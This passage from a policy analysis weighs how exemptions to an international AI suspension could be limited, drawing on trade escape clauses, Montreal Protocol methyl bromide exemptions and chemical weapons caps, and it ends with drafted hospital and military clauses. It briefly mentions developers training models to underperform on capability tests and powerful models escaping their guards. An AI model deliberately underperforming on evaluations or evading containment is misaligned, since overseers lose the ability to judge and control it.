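Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, study this problem in trade. In their model, governments agree to keep tariffs low without knowing how hard domestic companies will later press for protection. In each period, a government can comply, break the agreement or use an escape clause. The clause lets it raise tariffs for that period if it openly pays an agreed penalty. It then returns to compliance with its reputation intact and faces no retaliation.

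The same argument applies to the game above. Suppose monitoring is perfect and δ is 0.6. The future benefits of the pledge are then worth 3 to A (a gain of 2 in each later period, weighted by 0.6, 0.36 and so on). A would gain only 2 by cheating in an ordinary period, so it complies. But if a wave of cyberattacks makes running its AI for one period worth 7 more than halting it, A gains more by running the AI than it loses when the pledge ends, so it breaks the pledge.

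An escape clause with a penalty of 2.5 would save it. During the attacks A would pay 2.5, run its AI and then halt again. In ordinary periods it would not use the clause, because it would be paying 2.5 to gain 2. The penalty has to be within a fairly narrow range. At 1, A would use the clause in every period, and the halt would exist only on paper. At 4, A would break the pledge during the attacks, since the penalty would exceed the 3 that the pledge is worth to it. (The example treats such emergencies as too rare to affect the pledge's future value.)

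Rosendorff and Milner conclude that escape clauses make agreements last longer, provided that governments lose something by using them. They also expect the clauses to make agreements easier to reach. Governments bargain less stubbornly over terms they can suspend in an emergency, and some would never sign without that option.

Trade records support the idea that governments use an exemption less often when it costs them more. The main escape clause in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade required a government to compensate the exporters it harmed or accept retaliation. Governments used it 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the agreement's antidumping rules, which let them tax unfairly cheap imports without paying compensation, more than 2,000 times from 1970 onward. Governments and industries clearly preferred the antidumping rules, but the two provisions deal with somewhat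 different complaints, so cost may not be the only reason.

### Whether AI meets the conditions

An AI suspension would face a lot of unpredictable domestic pressure. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI. Hospitals and utilities that lost their models would lobby as well. Rosendorff and Milner note that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, most of the SALT agreements on strategic weapons and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had no escape clause. They suggest that arms control involves fewer domestic groups, so leaders have less reason to fear sudden pressure. By this reasoning, a suspension that affected whole economies would need an escape clause more than those treaties did.

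The usual national-security exemption, however, is a poor match for the clause they describe, because it is permanent, requires no sacrifice and often allows secrecy. In their model, the other parties must see that a government has used the clause and given something up to do so. A defense ministry that runs exempt AI every day without giving anything up is in the same position as the state with a penalty of 1.

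Payment also matters because outsiders cannot measure need. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) examines trade agreements in which only each government knows how much political pressure it faces. Military need is at least as hard for a rival to judge. A ministry that gives up something valuable to keep a system running provides better evidence of need than one that merely asserts it.

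The argument for escape clauses also depends on a government being able to return to where it was. A government can lift a tariff after a year, and trade resumes. It can likewise switch on an existing AI model to deal with a cyberattack and switch it off afterward. Training is different because the new model still exists after the emergency, and even if its developers delete the files, they remember how they built it. The argument therefore works reasonably well for the temporary use of existing models but badly for training new ones.

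A right to withdraw could give governments flexibility instead of exemptions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects governments' views on AI to change faster than their views in most other fields, and argues that an agreement without a plausible way out is more likely to be violated. Finke recommends a fixed term, after which a new organization would set the conditions for relaxing the limits, plus a right to leave in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months.

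Withdrawal is safer for the rival than a vague exemption because it is done openly. But a government that only wants to keep one diagnostic model running should not have to abandon the whole pledge.

### Easy pledges and full compliance

States may comply very well with a pledge that has generous exemptions because it requires so little of them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made this argument about treaties in general in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996). In their view, states choose which treaties to sign and prefer those they can easily keep. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less without making more mistakes, because it has switched to easier pieces. They were replying to scholars who had observed that states usually comply with treaties even when nobody punishes violations, and had concluded that enforcement matters little.

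A treaty's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Deeper agreements offer larger gains but an even larger temptation to cheat, so they need stronger punishment. In one tariff example, where governments are very patient (a discount factor δ of 0.95), a threat to suspend cooperation for two periods is enough to enforce a 5% tariff cut. Even a threat to end cooperation forever cannot enforce a cut of more than about 37%.

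The history of arms control mostly fits the idea that stricter limits are more tempting to break. The SALT II agreement of 1979 allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was much stricter, and several parties cheated. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers also exceeded the limit. The treaty still restrained battleship building, so a strict agreement with some violations may achieve more than a loose one that every party keeps.

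Downs and colleagues concede that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the first START agreement were deep and had no enforcement provisions. They suggest that these treaties look deeper than they were because the Soviet system was disappearing. That explanation is weaker for the INF Treaty, signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union broke up.

A shallow AI pledge is also easier to keep in the repeated game. Suppose wide exemptions reduce the value of a mutual halt from 3 to 1.5 and the value of secretly running the remaining forbidden systems from 5 to 1.75. With *d* at 0.25 and *f* at 0.1, a state would need a δ of at least 0.83 to keep this pledge, compared with 0.95 for the full halt. But the pledge would improve on an open race by only 0.5 per period instead of 2, a difference that an official report of perfect compliance would not show.

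The depth of a suspension depends partly on which AI activities it stops. A suspension that banned all large training runs but exempted every hospital, bank and army from limits on using existing models would look shallow to most users. It could be very deep if new, more capable models are the main danger, though less so if existing models can do most of the work of building the new ones.

Negotiators can also reach a deeper agreement by leaving out reluctant countries. Downs and colleagues suggest that this may be why many deep agreements have few members, though they are unsure whether the trade-off between depth and membership is unavoidable. Leaving countries out of an AI suspension would be risky. MIRI argues that one careless project outside the agreement could build a superintelligence that endangers everyone, and that outsiders could attract researchers from countries that had halted.

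MIRI would offer outside countries access to supervised computing and safe applications if they joined, rather than exemptions. Those that refused would face import bans on their AI services and be unable to buy advanced chips. This could work on countries that depend on the United States, China and their allies for hardware, but not on the United States and China themselves. A suspension would mean little without those two countries, and they are the most likely to insist on exempting their armed forces.

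### One exempt consortium or no exceptions

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ operations to train, with no exemption for military systems. Systems above 10²¹ operations would need safeguards and regulation. Governments would review the upper limit at least once a year. A party could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

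A related plan, Miotti's *Taking control* (2023), would ban development above the same limit except within a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), describes a single, heavily guarded facility in a neutral country, possibly Singapore, with researchers from the member states. Its researchers would start with models no more capable than existing ones, try to make them provably safe, and move on to stronger models only if they succeeded. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific and medical discoveries.

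One exemption shared through a consortium would preserve the incentive to comply much better than a separate exemption for each army. Any training run above the limit outside the consortium would be a violation, whatever its purpose, so the exemption would hardly affect the detection or false-alarm rates. Sharing the consortium's discoveries would also make the halt more valuable to its members.

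Leaks are the main weakness of putting all the researchers in one institution. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that if a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model became public, it could make the largest models far more capable. They would vet research before sharing it, even with member states, and prohibit scientists from doing similar work after they leave. They also admit that having only one institution could slow safety research.

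Opponents of any exception argue that the limit exists because nobody knows how to build more powerful AI safely, and that this applies to an international consortium as much as to a company or an army. Guards and isolated networks protect a model from thieves, but they may not contain a model more capable than its guards. If the limit is low enough that exceeding it would be safe, governments will ask why their own urgent projects cannot exceed it too. A ban that applies to everyone is also easier to defend in public than one that exempts a single group.

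The objection is strongest if danger appears suddenly, before tests reveal it. If danger increases gradually, the consortium could stop in time, as Hausenloy and colleagues intend, and their plan would be a reasonable way to find out whether stronger AI can be safe. Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty contains no exception for a consortium. It provides for an agency that would study how to control powerful AI and could lift the limit if it found compelling evidence of safety.

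Some supporters of slower development want more room for research, arguing that studying stronger models and using them as research assistants would speed up safety work, and that people can control models somewhat more capable than today's. Advocates of a full halt reply that an AI able to do the hardest safety research would already be too dangerous to trust. Gan's results partly support an exemption for safety research. When both countries commit to the same verified safety research during a pause, the agreement in the main example lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9. But this result assumes inspectors can tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable, and the two often overlap.

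Skeptics doubt that a great power would sign either version. A leader who agreed to a strict limit would have to persuade generals, companies and voters to give up an advantage, perhaps permanently. A consortium would also give control of the most powerful technology to an institution that no single government ran. One discouraging precedent is the 1946 United States proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority, which the Soviet Union rejected. Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave political feasibility aside.

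How well this reply persuades leaders depends on what they believe about the systems above the limit. If they think such systems are dangerous mainly in a rival's hands, they will see a ban without exemptions as disarmament and will demand a military exception or refuse to sign. If they think the systems could escape anyone's control, their own secret project threatens them too. In the repeated game, suppose secretly running AI has a 40% chance of ruining A too, leaving it with 0 for that period instead of 5. The expected value of cheating then falls from 5 to 3, no better than halting. At any higher risk, A would have no reason to cheat, even if B could never catch it, and no reason to want an exemption for such systems.

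## Ways to limit an exemption

Governments that insist on an exemption can still agree to limit its size. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, made countries justify every tonne of a pesticide that their farmers wanted to keep using. The Chemical Weapons Convention caps the amount of nerve agent that a country may keep for research and defense. Negotiators could adapt similar limits to AI.

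### Methyl bromide for farmers

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that farmers used to kill pests in the soil before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other crops. It also destroys ozone. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing it from January 1, 2005, and developing countries ten years later. The treaty text, reproduced by the University of Oregon, exempts uses that the member governments agree are critical.

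The governments adopted the criteria in 1997, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*. A use is critical only if losing methyl bromide would significantly disrupt the market and the user has no feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, a country may produce or import the gas only if it has done everything feasible to reduce use and emissions, cannot meet the need from existing stocks, and is helping to end the exemption by working to develop substitutes and get them approved.

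To request an exemption, a government submits a nomination in which it names the crop and the amount of methyl bromide and explains why the alternatives won't work. *2009 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* shows, for example, that the United States sent its request for 2009, covering 15 crops or uses, in December 2006. An international committee of specialists then questions the government and recommends all, part or none of the amount. If information is missing, the committee must answer "unable to assess", under working rules published by the Ozone Secretariat. It does not review the claim about market disruption, which Decision IX/6 leaves to the nominating government. The member governments make the final decision at their annual meeting.

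Even tiny requests go through this whole process. In 2024 Canada asked for 2.85 tonnes of methyl bromide for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. According to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), the committee asked for more information, noted that concerns about groundwater ruled out the main substitutes, and recommended the full amount.

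### The dispute over American requests

The procedure nearly broke down before the first exemptions took effect. The United States had cut its methyl bromide production to 30% of the 1991 level, but CBS News reported that the country asked to raise it to 38.2% in 2005 and 37% in 2006, when production was supposed to have stopped.

Governments failed to agree on exemptions in November 2003 and had to hold the treaty's first extraordinary meeting the following March. The European Community wanted yearly approvals and shrinking amounts, while the United States wanted multi-year approvals. Developing countries feared that their farmers would give up the pesticide and then have to compete with American farmers who still had it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–26 March 2004* (2004) mentions rumors that the United States might leave the treaty. Some delegates called the exemption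 requests from the United States, Spain and Italy excessive, according to the Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–26 November 2004* (2004).

The compromise set separate limits on use and new supply. American farmers could use 8,942 tonnes in 2005, but the country could produce or import only 7,659 tonnes and had to take the rest from stocks, according to Expatica's *France among states to keep danger pesticide*. The approval lasted one year. Later in 2004, governments raised the American total for 2005 to 9,553 tonnes.

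Many delegates also complained that the specialists gave governments the "benefit of the doubt" on claims the specialists could not check. The rule about answering "unable to assess" partly dealt with this. But the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVI/2* also gave particular weight to a government's nomination if the specialists could not justify their recommendation on technical and economic grounds.

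### Why one exemption shrank and another did not

The Montreal Protocol has a separate exemption for quarantine and pre-shipment uses, in which companies fumigate goods to stop pests from crossing borders. Countries report how much they use, but they need no approval and have no cap. The table gives the amounts in tonnes.

| Year | Critical uses approved, United States | Critical uses approved, all developed countries | Quarantine and pre-shipment, worldwide |
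|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 16,050 | About 10,000 |
| 2008 | 5,356 | 6,990 | About 10,000 |
| 2011 | 2,055 | 2,343 | About 10,000 |
| 2014 | 442 | 484 | About 10,000 |
| 2017 | 0 | 35 | About 10,000 |
| 2024 | 0 | 4 | About 8,000 |

In 2026 no country asked for a critical-use exemption, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Progress Report* (2026).

The exempted amounts fell mainly because countries asked for less each year as substitutes reached the market. The annual review probably encouraged smaller requests, since a government had to show each time that it was looking for alternatives. Refusals explain little of the decline, as governments approved 86% of the tonnage that developed countries requested for 2005. Old stocks make the decline look faster than it was. American companies held about 13,000 tonnes in 2004, more than the American exemption for 2005,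 and farmers who drew on such stocks had not necessarily switched to a substitute.

Quarantine use stayed high for reasons besides the lack of a cap. A farmer with a poor substitute loses part of a crop, but a port with one may let a new pest into the country. Some importing countries also require methyl bromide, as India does for logs from Uruguay. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defended the exemption as a way to protect trade and the supply of imported fruit and vegetables. Trade has also grown, and the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) cites preliminary data suggesting that quarantine use per unit of trade may have fallen.

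But the lack of substitutes cannot explain all of it. The Ozone Secretariat (2024) estimated that available alternatives could replace 30–40% of quarantine and pre-shipment use. New Zealand cut its use from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024 by switching to other treatments and recapturing the gas, though it also moved some fumigation to India. The Ozone Secretariat (2019) found that several countries had cut their use by half or more, about 3,500 tonnes in total, but that increases elsewhere had canceled the gain, which a worldwide cap would have prevented.

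The uncapped exemption also attracted uses that other countries had to justify. The United States is the only country that classifies soil treatment for nursery plants as quarantine. In 2009 this use took up to 1,476 tonnes, equal to about a third of the American critical-use exemption for that year. Nurseries elsewhere had to go through the yearly procedure and eventually stopped using the gas. If an AI suspension had a strict exemption for hospitals and a loose one for defense, users would have a similar reason to describe their work as defense.

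### One tonne of nerve agent

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the most dangerous agents, including sarin, VX and mustard gas, in Schedule 1. A country may make and keep them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. It may hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined, and acquire no more than one tonne in any year. A tonne is very little for an army, given that Russia once declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, but it could still kill a great many people.

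The convention's Verification Annex also limits where a country may make these chemicals:

| Site | Limit | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" | The national limit of one tonne; no reaction vessel above 100 liters, and no more than 500 liters in total for vessels larger than 5 liters | Yes |
| One other facility for protective purposes | 10 kg a year | Yes |
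| Other facilities for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | 10 kg a year each | Yes, if they make more than 100 g a year |

A country must declare a new small-scale facility at least 180 days before it opens. Every year the country reports what each declared site made and is expected to make next. It must give 30 days' notice before sending Schedule 1 chemicals to another member, and may not send them to countries outside the convention. Inspectors visit the declared sites and can install monitoring instruments.

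The limits on vessel size are particularly useful because inspectors can measure a vessel without judging the chemist's intent. A facility with a 2,000-liter vessel breaks the rule even if all its work is defensive.

Quantity limits do not stop a government that hides its production or ignores the treaty. Wasil and colleagues point out that Syria used chemical weapons and failed to cooperate with inspectors, and the other members suspended some of its rights. The limits also apply only to listed chemicals. The members did not add Novichok nerve agents to the list until 2019, the year after attackers used one in Salisbury, England.

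Nerve agent is easier to ration than AI. An army needs many tonnes of it, and each tonne takes time and equipment to make. But a government can copy a model's files in minutes, so a limit of one model does little to restrict its use of AI unless the limit also covers the chips that run the model.

### Eight limits for an AI exemption

An exemption from an AI suspension can leave strong systems running, widen over time, or make permitted work look like cheating. The limits below address different parts of the problem, so negotiators would need to combine several. Measures marked "author's suggestion" in the last column adapt ideas from other agreements and do not come from published AI proposals.

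| Limit | Main problem it addresses | What inspectors must verify | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list of named uses | Widening | What people use each model for | Author's suggestion; Scher and colleagues have an open list |
| Cap on exempt compute that falls each year | Widening | The number of exempt chips | Author's suggestion, after methyl bromide |
| Ceiling on capability | Strong systems left running | Each exempt model's abilities | Author's suggestion |
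| Frozen models | Exempt systems that grow stronger | That nobody has changed the model or trained another | Scher and colleagues |
| Separate declared facilities | Confusion with cheating | Locations, chips and connections | Author's suggestion, after the chemical weapons rules; Scher and colleagues require declared sites but not separate ones |
| Equal exemptions | Strong systems left running on one side | Both sides' totals | Author's suggestion, after the chemical weapons rules |
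| Independent review | Widening | Evidence that the user needs the system | Scher and colleagues' technical body; methyl bromide |
| Automatic expiry | Widening | That the system is off after the deadline | Author's suggestion, after methyl bromide |

### Limits on which AI may run

**A closed list** names every exempt use, and no other use is exempt. It would contain "reading diagnostic scans" rather than "healthcare", and both parties would have to agree to any addition. Officials could not widen the exemption by reinterpreting a broad term, as they can with the official definitions of critical sectors. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is looser, because its list of permitted training runs ends with "other activities".

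If the drafters forgot to include ambulance dispatch in the list of exempt uses, dispatchers would lose their AI until the parties amended the list. Users could also get around the list by relabeling their work as an exempt use, as American nurseries did. Inspectors would find this hard to catch if the users had a general-purpose model, but much easier if they had a narrow one that could only read scans.

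**A falling cap on exempt compute** limits how many chips all of a country's exempt users may run, whatever they use them for. In an earlier example, exempt use grew from 15 to 75 units of compute as officials exempted more organizations. With a cap of 15 units, officials could give compute to a bank only by taking it from a hospital or the army, so they would have good reason to turn the bank down. Inspectors can also count chips more reliably than they can judge what the chips are used for.

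The cap would be hardest on users whose needs grow, such as hospitals in an epidemic. It could also start too high, because every government would have an incentive to exaggerate its needs before the first limit was set. A fixed schedule would be stricter than the methyl bromide rules, under which governments promised only to aim for steady reductions.

More efficient AI could cancel out cuts to the compute cap if the exemption allowed training. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a cap that fell by 25% a year would still allow 2.25 times as much effective training after one year and more than 11 times as much after three. The cap would have to fall by two-thirds every year to hold effective training constant. A single discovery can have an even larger effect. They also cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the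 computation needed about sevenfold. A suspension of research should slow such progress, but a compute cap still works best with a ban on training.

**A capability ceiling** lets exempt users run only models below an agreed level of ability. It deals most directly with the risk that a suspension switches off thousands of weak systems and leaves the strongest ones on. Both governments could give every exempt model the same tests, such as how well it finds software flaws or helps with AI research.

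Defenders would have to work with a weaker model than some attackers outside the pledge might have. The tests could also mislead, because a developer can train a model to do badly on a test and a user can make a weak model more capable by giving it better tools. Like the list of nerve agents, the tests would cover only the dangers that negotiators had thought of. Negotiators might do better to name specific model versions that both sides have already studied. That would suit commercial models, but few armed forces would give a rival a secret model to test.

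**Frozen models** may run, but nobody may improve them. This is the main approach in Scher and colleagues' draft. Inspectors could record a cryptographic hash of each model's files, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in them. They could then compare it with the hash of the model in use, without reading the files.

A frozen model goes out of date. A hospital's model would lack information about new diseases, and attackers would have years to look for ways around its safeguards. The parties could allow repairs that use methods from an approved list. Scher and colleagues propose the same control for the medium-sized training runs that their treaty would permit.

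The freeze does not stop people from getting more out of the same model. They can connect it to new tools, let it work longer on each problem, or use its answers to train another model. A government could also train the strongest model it can just before the pledge takes effect and declare it an existing model, much as American companies entered 2005 with large stocks of methyl bromide. Negotiators could prevent this by choosing a cut-off date earlier than the start of the talks, if they could establish when each developer finished training its models.

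### Limits on places and parties

**Separate declared facilities** keep exempt AI away from all other computing. Scher and colleagues would already require large groups of chips to be kept at monitored sites, but one site could serve both exempt and ordinary customers. If exempt work had its own buildings, a busy AI data center anywhere else would be suspicious. This would lower the false-alarm rate without lowering the detection rate.

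Hospitals would have to send scans to a distant site and would lose the service if the connection failed. Armed forces would object more strongly, because they could not run exempt models on ships or aircraft, and an enemy would know which building to attack. The rule also does nothing about cheating inside the building. Inspectors need a physical limit for that, like the one on reaction vessels. The closest equivalent is slow connections between groups of chips, which inspectors could check under managed access.

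**Equal exemptions** give both sides the same allowance. The one-tonne limit on nerve agents, for example, is the same for the United States and Luxembourg. For AI, the parties would first have to decide what to make equal. Suppose country A has a million AI chips and country B has 300,000. If each exempts 2%, A keeps 20,000 chips running and B keeps 6,000, which preserves A's lead. If each may keep 6,000, they have the same number running, but A has to switch off a larger share of its chips than B does.

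Giving both sides the same number of exempt chips is easy to explain to the public and easy to check once inspectors can count chips on both sides. But a country with four times as many patients would get the same allowance for its hospitals, so equal numbers make more sense for military AI than for medical AI. Each side might also demand whatever the other had asked for. If A wanted 5,000 chips for missile warning and B wanted 5,000 for its intelligence service, both could end up with 10,000. And with the same number of chips, the side with better models would be stronger.

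### Review and expiry

**Independent review** means someone other than the user decides whether the user needs the exemption. The reviewers could ask a hospital how many radiologists it employs and test whether an older system reads scans accurately enough. They would need the power to refuse an exemption. Otherwise they would have little more influence than the whaling commission's scientists had over permits that governments issued to their own fleets.

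The applicant has to prepare evidence, reveal some of it to outsiders and wait for an answer. Review fails if the experts depend on the applicant for information, as the methyl bromide specialists often did. An AI panel would depend on applicants even more, because many people who understand frontier models work for the companies and governments that would apply. Reviewers could reject any application that lacked evidence, but they might then turn down a small hospital because of poor paperwork.

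**Automatic expiry** ends an exemption on a fixed date unless the parties agree to renew it, so the user has to make the case for keeping the AI on. Expiry would also help keep users from becoming more dependent on AI while they are exempt. A hospital that has to reapply every year could be required to show how many radiologists it had trained since its last application, just as governments had to show that they were looking for substitutes for methyl bromide.

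Inspectors would have little to check beyond whether the system was off. But the user could not plan far ahead, which is a reasonable argument for the longer approvals the United States wanted in 2004. Renewals can also become routine. Australia's approved amount of methyl bromide fell only from 29.8 tonnes in 2015 to 29.0 in 2023, although the specialists reviewed it regularly. It then dropped to zero in 2024. An expiry date alone therefore does not guarantee progress, and the parties might do better to make each renewal smaller than the last.

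### A clause for hospitals

The following clause, drafted by the author, combines most of these limits. It assumes that two states have agreed to switch off their frontier models.

1. Hospitals on List A may use the models on List B to read diagnostic scans, and for nothing else.
2. List B contains only models that existed on the cut-off date. Nobody may train or alter them, except to repair a security flaw by a method that both parties have approved.
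3. Each party may run these models only at the two facilities it names on List C, on no more than 500 H100 chips in total. The limit falls to 375 chips in the second year and 281 in the third.
4. The exemption ends after 12 months. The parties shall renew it for another 12 months if a joint medical panel finds that the hospitals still cannot manage with their own staff or an older system.
5. If the panel has not decided by the deadline, the models may run for 60 more days.

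The limit of 500 chips is based on a hypothetical country with 1,000 hospitals that each send 400 scans a day. If a scan takes one chip 20 seconds, the country needs 8 million chip-seconds a day, or about 93 chips running nonstop. The remaining chips cover busy hours and breakdowns. The second facility lets hospitals keep working if the first one fails.

Even this small allowance could be misused, because the 407 chips that are idle on average could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations (roughly 700,000 chip-hours) in about ten weeks. Inspectors would therefore have to visit more often than every ten weeks, or make sure the connections between groups of chips were too slow for training. They could also have the operator keep some of the spare chips switched off under seal.

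The use is fairly easy to check. Scans go in and short medical reports come out, so a filter could block anything else. Inspectors would not need to know the patients' names. The panel can compare the hospitals' staffing with their workload. If the panel is too generous, a few hundred chips are used to read scans for a year longer than necessary, which poses little threat to the other country. The 60 extra days protect patients if the panel is slow, but a government could exploit them by delaying its evidence.

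### A clause for the armed forces

A military clause, also the author's draft, can follow the same plan:

1. Each party's armed forces may use one model on List D to find and repair weaknesses in their own networks, and for nothing else.
2. The model must have existed on the cut-off date. Nobody may train or alter it.
3. Each party may run the model at one declared facility, on no more than 5,000 H100 chips.
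4. On 24 hours' notice, the other party's inspectors may count the chips, examine the connections between them and check the model's hash. They may not read requests or answers.
5. The exemption ends for both parties after 12 months unless both agree to renew it.

The first article is close to unenforceable. Inspectors are not allowed to read the requests, which might not reveal their purpose anyway. The parties can limit which model the armed forces use and how many chips run it, but they have to trust each other about what it is used for. A rival should therefore accept the clause only if it could tolerate the model being used for attack.

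A violation could also happen much faster. If the armed forces turned all 5,000 chips to training, they could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about six days, while the hospitals' spare chips would take ten weeks. Occasional visits would not be enough, so the parties would need slow connections or instruments that measured activity continuously. A defense ministry might worry that those instruments would reveal when its networks were under attack.

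Choosing the model is also difficult. If List D names a commercial model that both sides know, the rival can look for its weaknesses too. If it names a secret model, the hash shows that the model has not changed, but it doesn't show how capable the model was originally.

Renewal is probably the hardest part. A medical panel can judge a hospital's need from its staff and patients, but an army's need depends partly on what its rival can do, and under the fifth article that rival can veto renewal. It could wait until its own networks were well protected and then refuse to renew. The clause reduces this risk by ending both exemptions at once, so neither side can switch off only the other's model. Both sides would still be exposed to attacks by criminals and by states outside the pledge, and the party that faced more of these attacks would probably ask for an exemption without an expiry date.
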